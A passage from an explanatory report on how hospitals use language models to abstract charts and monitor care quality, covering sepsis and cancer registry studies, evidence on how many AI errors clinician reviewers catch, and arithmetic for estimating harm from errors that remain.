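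Better notes record why a patient received less fluid and make the measure fairer to the physician, but they don't necessarily mean better treatment. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't settle whether patients benefited. Better compliance itself may not save lives. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025), a systematic review of SEP-1 and mortality, urged CMS to reconsider tying the measure to payment.

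Other hospitals might see a different effect. In UCSD's comparison group, 70% of cases already passed, whereas average compliance among US hospitals is about 49%, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. A hospital with more failures has more room to improve, but it may lack a sepsis director who can call physicians.

The model and the expert reviewers agreed in 92% of cases. If the experts were always right, the model's error rate was about 8%, and without review, wrong emails would have been sent about roughly 14 of the 180 patients in the feedback group. The share of the model's errors that the experts caught is unknown because nobody independently checked their decisions. The researchers also kept improving the system during the trial, so the 92% figure covers more than one version.

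The experts reviewed the cases within the measure, so they might never have seen a patient whom the model wrongly excluded. The palliative radiation error in the pilot could have excluded a patient this way. The sepsis director who telephoned physicians was also one of the three reviewers, so he could have known which group some patients were in when he judged their care.

The trial is good evidence that prompt, personal feedback improves scores on this measure. Human abstractors who read every chart at discharge might have achieved the same result, but few hospitals could afford them. The model made the feedback practical, with expert review to make it safer to send.

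### Short notes and long records

Abstraction can be much easier than SEP-1 when the questions are narrow and someone has already gathered the right notes. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* (Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested Microsoft Copilot on the records of 26 patients who had radiation treatment for painful joints. Copilot had to find pain scores from 0 to 10 at three points in time and improvement scores from 0 to 4 at two. It was instructed to give a supporting passage for each value and to answer "Not documented" when a score was missing or unclear.

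Two people had independently abstracted the same records and resolved their disagreements. Copilot exactly matched their agreed values for 72 of 78 pain scores and 49 of 52 improvement scores. No mismatch exceeded two points on the pain scale. Copilot invented no values, and it found one pain score that both people had missed.

Schwartz and colleagues call these differences minor because they did not change the study's conclusions, but they could still matter for an individual patient. If a clinic counted a two-point fall in pain as a successful treatment, a two-point error could cause it to record a successful treatment as a failure.

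The time per patient fell from about 30 minutes to two or three, including a light check of the output. Routine abstraction may not save as much time, because the researchers had already picked out the notes for each stage of treatment and a more careful review would take longer.

Results were much weaker on larger, messier records. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) compared five models' answers with the official registry entries for 5,939 cancer patients in North Carolina. The typical patient still had 39 reports after the researchers narrowed the records by type and date. The best models had F1 scores of about 0.8 for items such as the tumor's grade and stage. An F1 score combines missed and false answers into one number, with a maximum of 1.

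Dates were harder, and even the best models gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55% of the time. About 85% of their dates were within 30 days of the correct one. That accuracy may be good enough to identify candidates for a clinical trial, but it is useless for a measure with a three-hour deadline. The models in this comparison are from 2025 or earlier, and the newest ones would probably do better.

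Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the sepsis trial, was much weaker than the best models on the cancer records. It probably did better in San Diego because the sepsis system used it only for narrow questions about selected passages and left the coded data to ordinary software. A hospital should therefore test the complete system on its own records, since a model's score on another task is a poor predictor of how it will perform there.

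### Monitoring every discharge summary

The discharge summary project at Salford Royal Hospital in England used models to track an overall trend rather than to judge individual patients. Clinicians had graded about 47 summaries a month by hand, taking an average of 8 minutes 35 seconds on each.

In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama 4 on 1,876 summaries that clinicians had graded. The models classified each of three sections as "perfect" or not. The researchers then ran them on 107,000 summaries in about 14 minutes.

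Grading more summaries made the estimates of quality more precise. If 70% of summaries are perfect, a random sample of 47 will usually give a figure within 13 percentage points of the truth, and a sample of 1,000 within 3. The hospital's original chart showed a dip in quality at the end of 2019, but the dip disappeared when the models graded 1,000 summaries a month, which suggests that it was due to chance in the small sample.

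The models were good at judging the section that tells the patient's family doctor what to do next. They correctly identified 95.1% of the sections that clinicians had graded perfect (sensitivity) and 89.6% of those that clinicians had not graded perfect (specificity). The clinicians' grades were partly subjective, and the researchers did not measure how often two clinicians would have given the same grade.

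Results for the section on medication changes are harder to trust. The reported sensitivity was 97.1% and the specificity 73.0%. Clinicians had graded 90.3% of these sections perfect, so these figures imply an accuracy of about 95%, but the reported accuracy was 85.4%. The test may have used a different mix of summaries. A specificity of 73.0% means that the model called 27% of the imperfect medication sections perfect, which would be a serious weakness if the hospital relied on it to find summaries that needed correcting.

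The researchers argue that quality improvement doesn't need perfect accuracy, because it is valuable for showing patterns over time. Simple arithmetic shows why this can be true and when it isn't.

### Why a rate can survive errors that a patient's result cannot

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis, and 700 of them receive every required step. A model has a sensitivity of 95%, so it correctly passes 665 of the 700 and wrongly fails 35. Its specificity is 90%, so it correctly fails 270 of the other 300 and wrongly passes 30.

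The model passes 665 + 30 = 695 of the 1,000 patients, so the measured rate is 69.5%, close to the true rate of 70%. The model was wrong about 65 patients (6.5%), but its 35 false failures and 30 false passes nearly cancel out in the total. The errors still matter in individual cases, where 35 physicians could be criticized unfairly and 30 real lapses would go unnoticed.

The general formula is:

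measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The close match at 70% is partly luck. With this model, the two types of error cancel out exactly when the true rate is about 67%, and the measured rate drifts away from the truth on either side of that point:

| True rate | Measured rate | Patients with a wrong result | Share of reported failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
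| 90% | 86.5% | 5.5% | 33% |
| 70% | 69.5% | 6.5% | 11% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 5% |

If one hospital has a true rate of 90% and another has 50%, the model measures them at 86.5% and 52.5%. The better hospital still ranks higher, but its lead appears as 34 points instead of 40. The model also understates a hospital's improvement over time, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 8.5.

The last column matters most for feedback to physicians. About one reported failure in 20 is false at the hospital with a true rate of 50%, compared with one in three at the hospital with a true rate of 90%, even though the model is equally accurate at both. Better care leaves fewer real failures, so the model's mistakes make up more of the reported ones. As a hospital improves, a growing share of the criticism it sends physicians will therefore be false unless someone checks the reported failures first.

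A rate that is reliable for a whole hospital may also be badly wrong for a small group of patients, such as those of one physician. Physicians in the San Diego trial typically had five or six eligible patients each, so one wrong result would shift a physician's rate by 17 to 20 percentage points. If 6.5% of results are wrong, about a third of physicians with six patients will have at least one error.

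Even for large groups, comparisons are fair only if the model makes errors at the same rate in each group. Suppose two hospitals both have a true rate of 70%, but the second uses a note template that lowers the model's sensitivity to 85%. The first hospital's measured rate is still 69.5%, while the second's falls to 62.5%. Collecting more cases would not remove that seven-point difference, and the second hospital would look worse even though its patients received the same care.

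## How many errors expert reviewers catch

One wrong result can mislead a physician or keep a patient off a list, so the value of expert review depends on how many wrong results reviewers catch. In published studies, reviewers caught from about 16% to 82% of errors. Much of this variation comes from the type of error. For example, doctors in one emergency department caught 82% of one type and 27% of another. Most reviewers in these studies were doctors checking messages, notes or diagnoses, which differs in several ways from chart abstraction.

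### Errors planted in patient messages

Many US health systems use a model to draft doctors' replies to patient messages. Biro and colleagues ran a simulation to see how well physicians check these drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 drafts each to review, edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

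In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts and so caught about one in three. At least 13 physicians missed each error. One physician corrected all four drafts, and only five noticed that one draft put a child in danger. Afterward, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

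Twenty physicians and four errors are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. But no more than seven physicians caught any one error, so the low rate does not depend on a single unusually difficult draft.

In simulated patient encounters, junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the fabrications by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 13% of the clinicians found none. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) summarizes the study, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in September 2026. The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, so a hospital can't assume that reviewers will take extra care over the most important findings. More experienced clinicians might have found more.

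### Errors in a working emergency department

A trial in a pediatric emergency department, released in October 2026, tested review by doctors treating real patients. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents either assembled by staff from a standard template or drafted by a language model. They analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. They compared the errors in the drafts with the final records, so they could count the errors the doctors missed.

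In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), the doctors removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations (27%). Because the samples are small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference is probably real.

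An unsupported addition can look out of place to a doctor who has just examined the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like ordinary medical vocabulary. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and both phrases are common in medical records.

Overall, the doctors caught 24 of these 44 errors, or 55%. That rate applies only to this mix of errors. If three-quarters of the errors had been wrong expansions, doctors with the same skills would have caught about 41%. A hospital that uses another site's overall catch rate therefore also assumes that its own model makes the same mix of errors.

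The researchers rated no discrepancy in either group's final records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring about the children's immediate care, but with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of records with serious discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%. The rating also covers only the record's use at the time. An abbreviation error that did no harm at discharge could later lead an abstractor or another model to put the child in the wrong group when reading the record for a registry.

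### Advice that changes the reviewer's own judgment

A reviewer may also start to reason from the model's mistake. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on using AI and judging its output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received the advice unchanged, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

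*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that physicians given unchanged AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the advice.

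These scores cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the other three, the drop there was about 28 points. The training did not remove the effect, but because every participant had been trained, the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. The trial did not test that claim, because no group received the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook. Their objection matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because if physicians defer to any plausible advice, teaching them about language models addresses only part of the problem. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better without the model.

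Experience gives reviewers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
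|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy differed more, and even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A hospital that tests its reviewers only on correct model output would learn very little about which of them can catch errors.

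### Edited drafts of hospital summaries

Editing a whole document is harder to score than checking one answer. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. For 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, it compared the physicians' account with one drafted by a model. Ten residents (doctors in training) read each patient's record for 10 minutes, then had three minutes to improve each version without knowing where it came from. Eight senior doctors compared the results, also without knowing the source.

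The senior doctors rated the edited AI versions as more complete but more prone to erroneous statements. They judged the physician's version freer of such statements in 26% of the 200 comparisons, and the AI version in 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight, and the doctors attributed many of them to awkward language or events in the wrong order.

The study does not report what share of errors the editing caught, because the senior doctors saw only the edited versions. Brief editing by doctors who had not treated the patient left more errors in the AI drafts than in the physicians' accounts. Some causes of these errors may no longer apply. The 2023 models had to work from summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events, and newer models can read longer records. The tool also now cites the clinical notes behind its statements.

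Editing can also make a good draft worse. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, reported by the urgent-care journal JUCM, six physicians worked from 50 patient cases. The AI drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, but only 4.23 after the physicians edited them, so the editing probably removed some useful content. The edited notes still scored higher than the notes the physicians wrote themselves, which scored 4.03.

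### Where reviewers catch most errors

Reviewers did much better with computer readings of electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* (2026) cites a study of readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. In 10% of cases, the missed error led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots.

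An older result from speech recognition shows an even higher catch rate. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of note-writing tools for dentistry, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review, a reduction of about 88%. But dictation software tries to reproduce what someone said, and a misheard word can produce an absurd sentence. In one test that the review describes, a speech tool turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into a minimum of ten minutes, an error that an orthodontist would probably notice. A language model's mistakes usually fit the surrounding text, so the older figure is a poor guide to how well reviewers catch them.

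People also find many errors when their only task is to look for them. For *RadMatch* (2026), a method of grading radiology reports, four radiologists marked errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had inserted. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two inserted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no inserted errors, they logged only three errors in total. Some of the logged errors may not have been the inserted ones, but if nearly all were, the radiologists found at least 60% of the inserted errors.

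### What makes an error hard to see

Reviewers probably miss errors most often because the errors look plausible. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that two of three commercial note-writing tools described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. A clinician can't listen to a patient's chest by telephone, but clinic notes normally include an examination, so a reader may not question it.

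O'Kane and colleagues argue that omissions may be especially hard to identify, but human reviewers do not always find them harder. Fox and colleagues cite planted-error research by Biro's group in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. In the message simulation, physicians were poor at catching both kinds, even though they had the patient's short message on the screen. An omission from a summary of a long hospital stay is probably harder to find, because the reviewer would have to search hundreds of pages for something the summary never mentions.

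Fox and colleagues asked language models to score clinical notes and checked whether each faulty note scored lower than a sound version of the same note. The models did fairly well when the fault was an added or altered statement, but were at or only slightly above chance when it was an omission. A hospital that adds a second model to help its reviewers may therefore get the least help with omissions.

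Reviewers also pay less attention when errors are rare. In the message simulation, 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and the researchers suggest that seeing so many good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. A more accurate model could have the same effect. Suppose a hospital replaces a model that is wrong 8% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time, and its reviewers' catch rate falls from 75% to 30% because they see so few errors. Uncaught errors would then fall from 2.0% of outputs to 1.4%, a drop of less than a third, even though the new model makes only a quarter as many errors.

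Time pressure probably contributes to missed errors, although none of these studies compared hurried and unhurried reviewers. The three-minute limit at NYU applied to every draft. The physician in the Large Language Expert study spent only seconds on each fact, rarely enough to check it. The physicians in Pakistan averaged 12.5 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice, so more time would not solve the whole problem.

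Disagreeing with a model also takes more work than agreeing with it. *Clinician in the loop*, a critique in The BMJ (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), describes a doctor who believes a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, reassure the patient, and risk legal liability if the tool turns out to be right. An abstractor faces a milder version of this problem when the software requires an explanation only for rejected answers.

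Errors are harder to catch when the reviewer is further from the source. A doctor who reviews a note a few hours after seeing the patient can compare it with her own memory. The NYU residents knew the case only from reading the record for 10 minutes. An abstractor checking a case four months after discharge never saw the patient and has to find the evidence in the record. A clinician checking a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram is closest to the source, because the whole tracing is beside the reading.

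Finally, a reviewer may make the same mistake as the model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Suppose a model and an abstractor are each wrong about 8 of every 100 records. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about fewer than one record in 100. If both get the same eight confusing records wrong, the abstractor catches none of the model's errors. In sepsis cases, shared mistakes are likely when the notes contain several possible start times. The overlap can also grow if the abstractor sees the model's answer first, as the mammography results suggest.

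### Why edits and signatures do not measure the catch rate

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe, a tool that drafts a clinic note from a recording of the visit, for 7,545 notes in two months. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

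Physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. They noticed omissions in 18.0% and fabrications in 11.5%, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Examples included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin that the physician had never given. Physicians noticed no problems in 68% of the drafts.

More than enough drafts were free of noticed errors to account for the 14.9% of notes left unedited, so physicians may have checked all of those notes and found nothing to fix. They may instead have left notes unedited regardless of quality, which would also fit the edit data. In that case, about 0.8% of all notes, or roughly 60 in two months, would have gone into the record with a serious error and no edits. The true number could be even higher, because the ratings include only errors that the physicians noticed.

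A high edit rate is not a reliable sign that reviewers are catching errors. Physicians edited about 85% of the UC Davis notes but found errors in only about 32% of the drafts they rated, which means many of the edits must have concerned style or detail. In the pediatric trial, doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but left 16 wrong expansions in place. In the message simulation, between 35% and 45% of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, but at least 65% missed each error. So for each error, at least four of the 20 physicians edited the draft and left the error in.

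Researchers can also overrate a model when reviewers make fewer edits to its drafts. The NYU residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the physicians' versions, and Small and colleagues took this as a sign that the AI drafts were better. But after editing, the AI drafts contained more false statements than the physicians' versions. Residents may have changed less of the AI text because the drafts were better organized, because the errors were harder to see, or both.

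Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily and how many they leave unedited. A change in either number needs investigation, because it could come from the model or from its reviewers.

A signature is even less informative, because it records who accepted responsibility for a document but not how much of it that person read. Nineteen of the 20 physicians in the message simulation approved at least one faulty reply. Regulators and the World Health Organization recommend clinician review, but Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that it makes busy doctors the final guarantors of an AI system's safety. They argue that this shifts responsibility from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. The catch rates support the claim that review is not a failsafe, but they do not show that it is useless, since doctors in the pediatric trial removed most of the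 unsupported statements. The objection is also weaker for a trained abstractor, who is not caring for patients at the same time.

Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires knowing the right answers, and experts' own work is an imperfect guide to them. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way. *Evaluating human–large language model interaction in clinical prediction rule calculation* (Narang, Devisetti and colleagues, 2026) studied data extraction for four pediatric trauma rules and found that improving the model's instructions also improved the study's reference answers.

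The measured catch rate also depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, started with 13,678 possible errors in 565 notes and confirmed 618 of them. Omissions made up 23.1% of its findings, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits, and according to the paper, differences in counting methods alone could produce such a gap. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians judged possible omissions in 25 hospital summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary on average, but both agreed on only 2.84. A reviewer who found two of the agreed omissions in each summary would have a catch rate of 70% if both clinicians had to confirm an omission, and 35% if one was enough.

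### Applying the results to quality-of-care work

Simulations let researchers count missed errors, but they change the work in ways that could raise or lower the catch rate. Errors are often more common in simulations than in real use. They appeared in 4 of 18 patient messages and in half of the cases in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan, whereas the sepsis model's results in San Diego differed from those of its expert reviewers in about 8% of cases. Frequent errors should make reviewers more suspicious, so people in routine work might catch a smaller share. But no real patient was at risk in the simulations, and some participants may have taken less care than in their own clinic.

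Doctors in real clinics can also ignore the model's drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes three projects in live record systems where clinicians initially used only 12% to 20% of the drafted replies. A clinician who discards a draft and writes her own reply has no chance to overlook the draft's errors. The projects in live record systems mostly measured use, editing, time and satisfaction, so they provide little evidence about errors in the drafts clinicians did use.

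*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found less influence on physicians than the simulations might suggest. Notes by physicians who received the chatbot's assessment were almost indistinguishable from notes by physicians who did not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the trial does not show how often physicians caught a wrong assessment, and comparing notes could easily miss a small number of accepted errors.

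Chart abstraction has some advantages over these tasks. The questions are narrow, the answers have official definitions, and checking is the reviewer's main job, as it was for the radiologists who did well. But abstractors have never met the patients they read about, and they answer the same questions hundreds of times.

The kind of error is therefore a better guide to how often reviewers will catch it than the reviewer's job title. In the invented sepsis case, the model mistook the billing time for the time of the dose. The billing time is in the record, and the reviewer was not there when the nurse gave the drug, so the mistake is more like a wrongly expanded abbreviation than an unsupported statement. Until a hospital has tested its own reviewers on such errors, it is safer to assume they will catch about a quarter of them than four-fifths.

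## Deciding which uses tolerate occasional errors

How a hospital uses the output determines whether it can accept the errors that reviewers miss. If a model gives the wrong date for a patient's last kidney test, reported yearly testing rates barely change, but a doctor who relies on that date to choose a drug dose could injure the patient.

### Five questions about each use

A quality team can work through five questions before it approves a use:

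1. Who acts on the output? An analyst who sees a surprising trend can look into it before doing anything. A patient who reads a discharge instruction will probably just follow it.
2. Does another check stand between the reviewer and the patient? A check counts only if the person can see the error and has a reason to look for it. A pharmacist who compares a dose with the patient's weight meets that standard, but a manager who signs a list of 200 names does not.
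3. How severe is the harm, and can anyone undo it? An apology makes up for an unnecessary letter, but nothing restores the months lost to a late cancer diagnosis.
4. Are the errors independent, or does one faulty rule produce them all? If one rule does, the team also has to consider the worst case.
5. What happens without the tool? The alternative may be a careful human process, a hurried one, or nothing at all.

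The team should ask these questions again whenever someone proposes a new use for the same output.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme for models that grade other models' medical output. It has three tiers of clinical risk, which determine all later requirements. The middle tier covers support work that may affect patients indirectly. In this tier, a person must verify the output before any clinical use, and this is the main protection for patients. The rates at which reviewers caught errors in published studies suggest that verification is too weak to protect patients on its own, so the second question is about a further check.

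### Grading how serious an error is

An error count is a poor measure of harm unless someone also grades the errors' severity. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, describe a grading platform called CREOLA. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and methods, using 25 transcripts in each.

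Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript to find fabrications, and every sentence of the transcript against the note to find omissions. They called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
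| Fabrications | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of fabrications) | 19 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) | 64 |

The notes studied by Asgari and colleagues had more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications, so a reviewer who looked only for false statements would leave most of the major errors in place. They conclude that fabrications are more likely to affect care because a larger share of them were major, which is true when comparing one fabrication with one omission.

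The overall rates combine results from good and bad methods, so they don't describe any one product. One structured prompt produced four major fabrications in 25 notes. When the researchers instead had the model extract a list of facts before writing, it produced 25 major fabrications. Another version of the prompt led to two major fabrications and no major omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that develops a note-writing product. Paid volunteer doctors labeled the sentences, but two authors reviewed the labels and scored the risk.

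CREOLA also has a risk score, adapted from safety methods for medical devices, that combines the likelihood of an error with its consequences. The same injury ranks higher when it affects several patients, which suits rule errors. The likelihood scale is less suitable for large programs, because any error in fewer than 1% of outputs counts as very unlikely. A hospital that produces 100,000 findings a year could have hundreds of errors in that category.

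Severity also depends on what the model has to find. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The questions covered facts such as tumor type and whether the patient was treated before surgery. Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate model, answered 95.3% correctly according to an automatic grader.

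An oncologist then reviewed the 78 answers that the grader had marked wrong. Fifteen were correct, 15 contained insignificant errors, and 48 contained clinically significant ones. Those 48 were 2.9% of all answers but about three-quarters of the answers with real errors. The latter share is much higher than in CREOLA, probably because nearly every question concerned a fact that matters in cancer care.

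The true rate of significant errors could be higher than 2.9%, because the oncologist did not review the answers that the grader had marked correct. The researchers had also removed questions that the oncologist answered differently when repeating the work two months later. These made up 12.6% of the original set and were probably among the hardest.

Clinicians often disagree about how severe a harm is. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), raters judging AI answers about eye disease agreed moderately on whether an answer was harmful (a kappa of 0.60) but less on how severe the harm was (0.37). A hospital should therefore use a few broad severity grades, have two people assign them, and treat small differences in scores with caution.

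### Error rates in more recent models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which grows in the upper throat behind the nose. The models answered questions at six stages of care, from the first tests to follow-up, using only the information available at that point. The researchers scored each answer against criteria written for that patient. They counted omissions separately from errors, which they defined as statements that contradicted the evidence or the criterion.

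| Model | Errors, all stages | Omissions, all stages | Errors in decisions about cancer stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.7% | 5.2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.8% | 8.3% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 4.1% | 11.7% | 28% |

These percentages are shares of criteria. Each answer had about 11 criteria of the relevant types, so GPT-5.1's 3.7% error rate works out to roughly four errors per ten answers. Before comparing error rates, a hospital has to check whether each one is a share of sentences, criteria or whole answers.

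A model's overall error rate can also be much lower than its error rate on the task a user needs it for. GPT-5.1's error rate for decisions about the cancer's stage was about eight times its overall rate. The models had to work out the stage from scans and examinations, which is harder than copying a stage that a doctor has already recorded. Even so, a cancer registry that relied on the overall rate could badly underestimate its errors.

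The wording of the request changed the results too. A vague request for the next clinical step lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models. A detailed checklist improved decisions in 28 models, but 28 models also became less faithful to the record. In the Finnish study, rewording a question turned a correct answer into a clinically significant error, or the reverse, in about 1% of cases. A team that changes its prompt should therefore measure the error rate again.

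Zhang and colleagues warn that their rates are not estimates of patient harm, because the cases they chose do not reflect how often each situation arises in practice. A language model did the scoring, and it agreed with physicians on 80% of ratings, compared with 84% agreement among physicians. The companies have since released newer models, which may make fewer errors.

Published fabrication rates vary widely between tasks. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, four models that summarized reports of stroke procedures had rates of 23% to 25%. The most common fabrication was naming the wrong side of the body for the blocked vessel.

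### Estimating the harm from remaining errors

Adding one factor to the earlier formula for remaining errors gives an estimate of the harm a use might cause:

expected harms = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × chance that a remaining error causes harm

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 2% contain an error, and reviewers catch 35% of the errors. Review then reduces the number of errors from 200 to 130. The table below compares a use where a remaining error has a 0.1% chance of causing harm with one where the chance is 5%. All the figures here and in the table are illustrative.

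| Catch rate | Remaining errors | Expected harms at a 0.1% chance | Expected harms at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 200 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 35% | 130 | 0.13 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.02 | 1 |

If each error has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, reviewing all 10,000 outputs prevents an average of only 0.07 harms, so the experts could probably do more good elsewhere. If the chance is 5%, the same review prevents an average of 3.5 harms but leaves 6.5. To reduce the remaining harms to an average of one, reviewers would need to catch 90% of the errors, but emergency doctors caught only 82% of the type of error they caught most often.

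The hospital could reach the same target in other ways. It could lower the model's error rate from 2% to about 0.3%, add a later check that stops 85% of the remaining errors, or restrict the tool to tasks where a mistake is less dangerous. Even then, an average of one harm leaves about a one-in-four chance of two or more harms if the errors are independent.

The chance that a remaining error causes harm is the hardest number to find. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review in which only one of 30 studies of medical summaries analyzed risks to patient safety. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that, across 100 visits, individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A low average can still include a few dangerous errors among many trivial ones.

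The chance that an error causes harm is easier to estimate in steps. For example, a discharge document might tell patients to keep taking a drug that the doctor has stopped. If 60% of patients would follow the instruction, the pharmacist misses half of these cases, and the drug injures one in six people who take it, the chance of harm is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/6, or 5%. For a wrong entry in an internal chart, there might be a 10% chance that staff act on the result, a 10% chance that they do so without rereading the records, and a 10% chance that the change hurts someone, so the chance of harm is 0.1%.

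An error that CREOLA grades as major *could* change a patient's care but often would not, so the share of errors graded major is different from this chance. The team should try a low and a high estimate of it. If the use is acceptable at only one of them, the team needs better data or another safeguard before going ahead. It should also calculate each level of severity separately, because a total that adds unnecessary phone calls to deaths is meaningless.

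### When one wrong rule affects thousands of patients

The formula is misleading for rule errors. Suppose a single rule produces all 10,000 outputs, the rule has a 2% chance of being wrong for everyone, and reviewers have a 35% chance of noticing if it is. The expected number of remaining errors is still 130, but the actual number will be either 0, with a 98.7% chance, or 10,000, with a 1.3% chance. With 10,000 errors, a 5% chance of harm per error would mean 500 harmed patients.

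For a rule, the team should therefore also calculate the worst case and decide whether it could accept it. The wrong age limit in the earlier screening example kept 24,000 overdue people off a health plan's list. Even if each person's chance of harm were only 0.1%, the mistake would be expected to harm 24 people. A few more hours of expert review would be a small burden compared with that harm.

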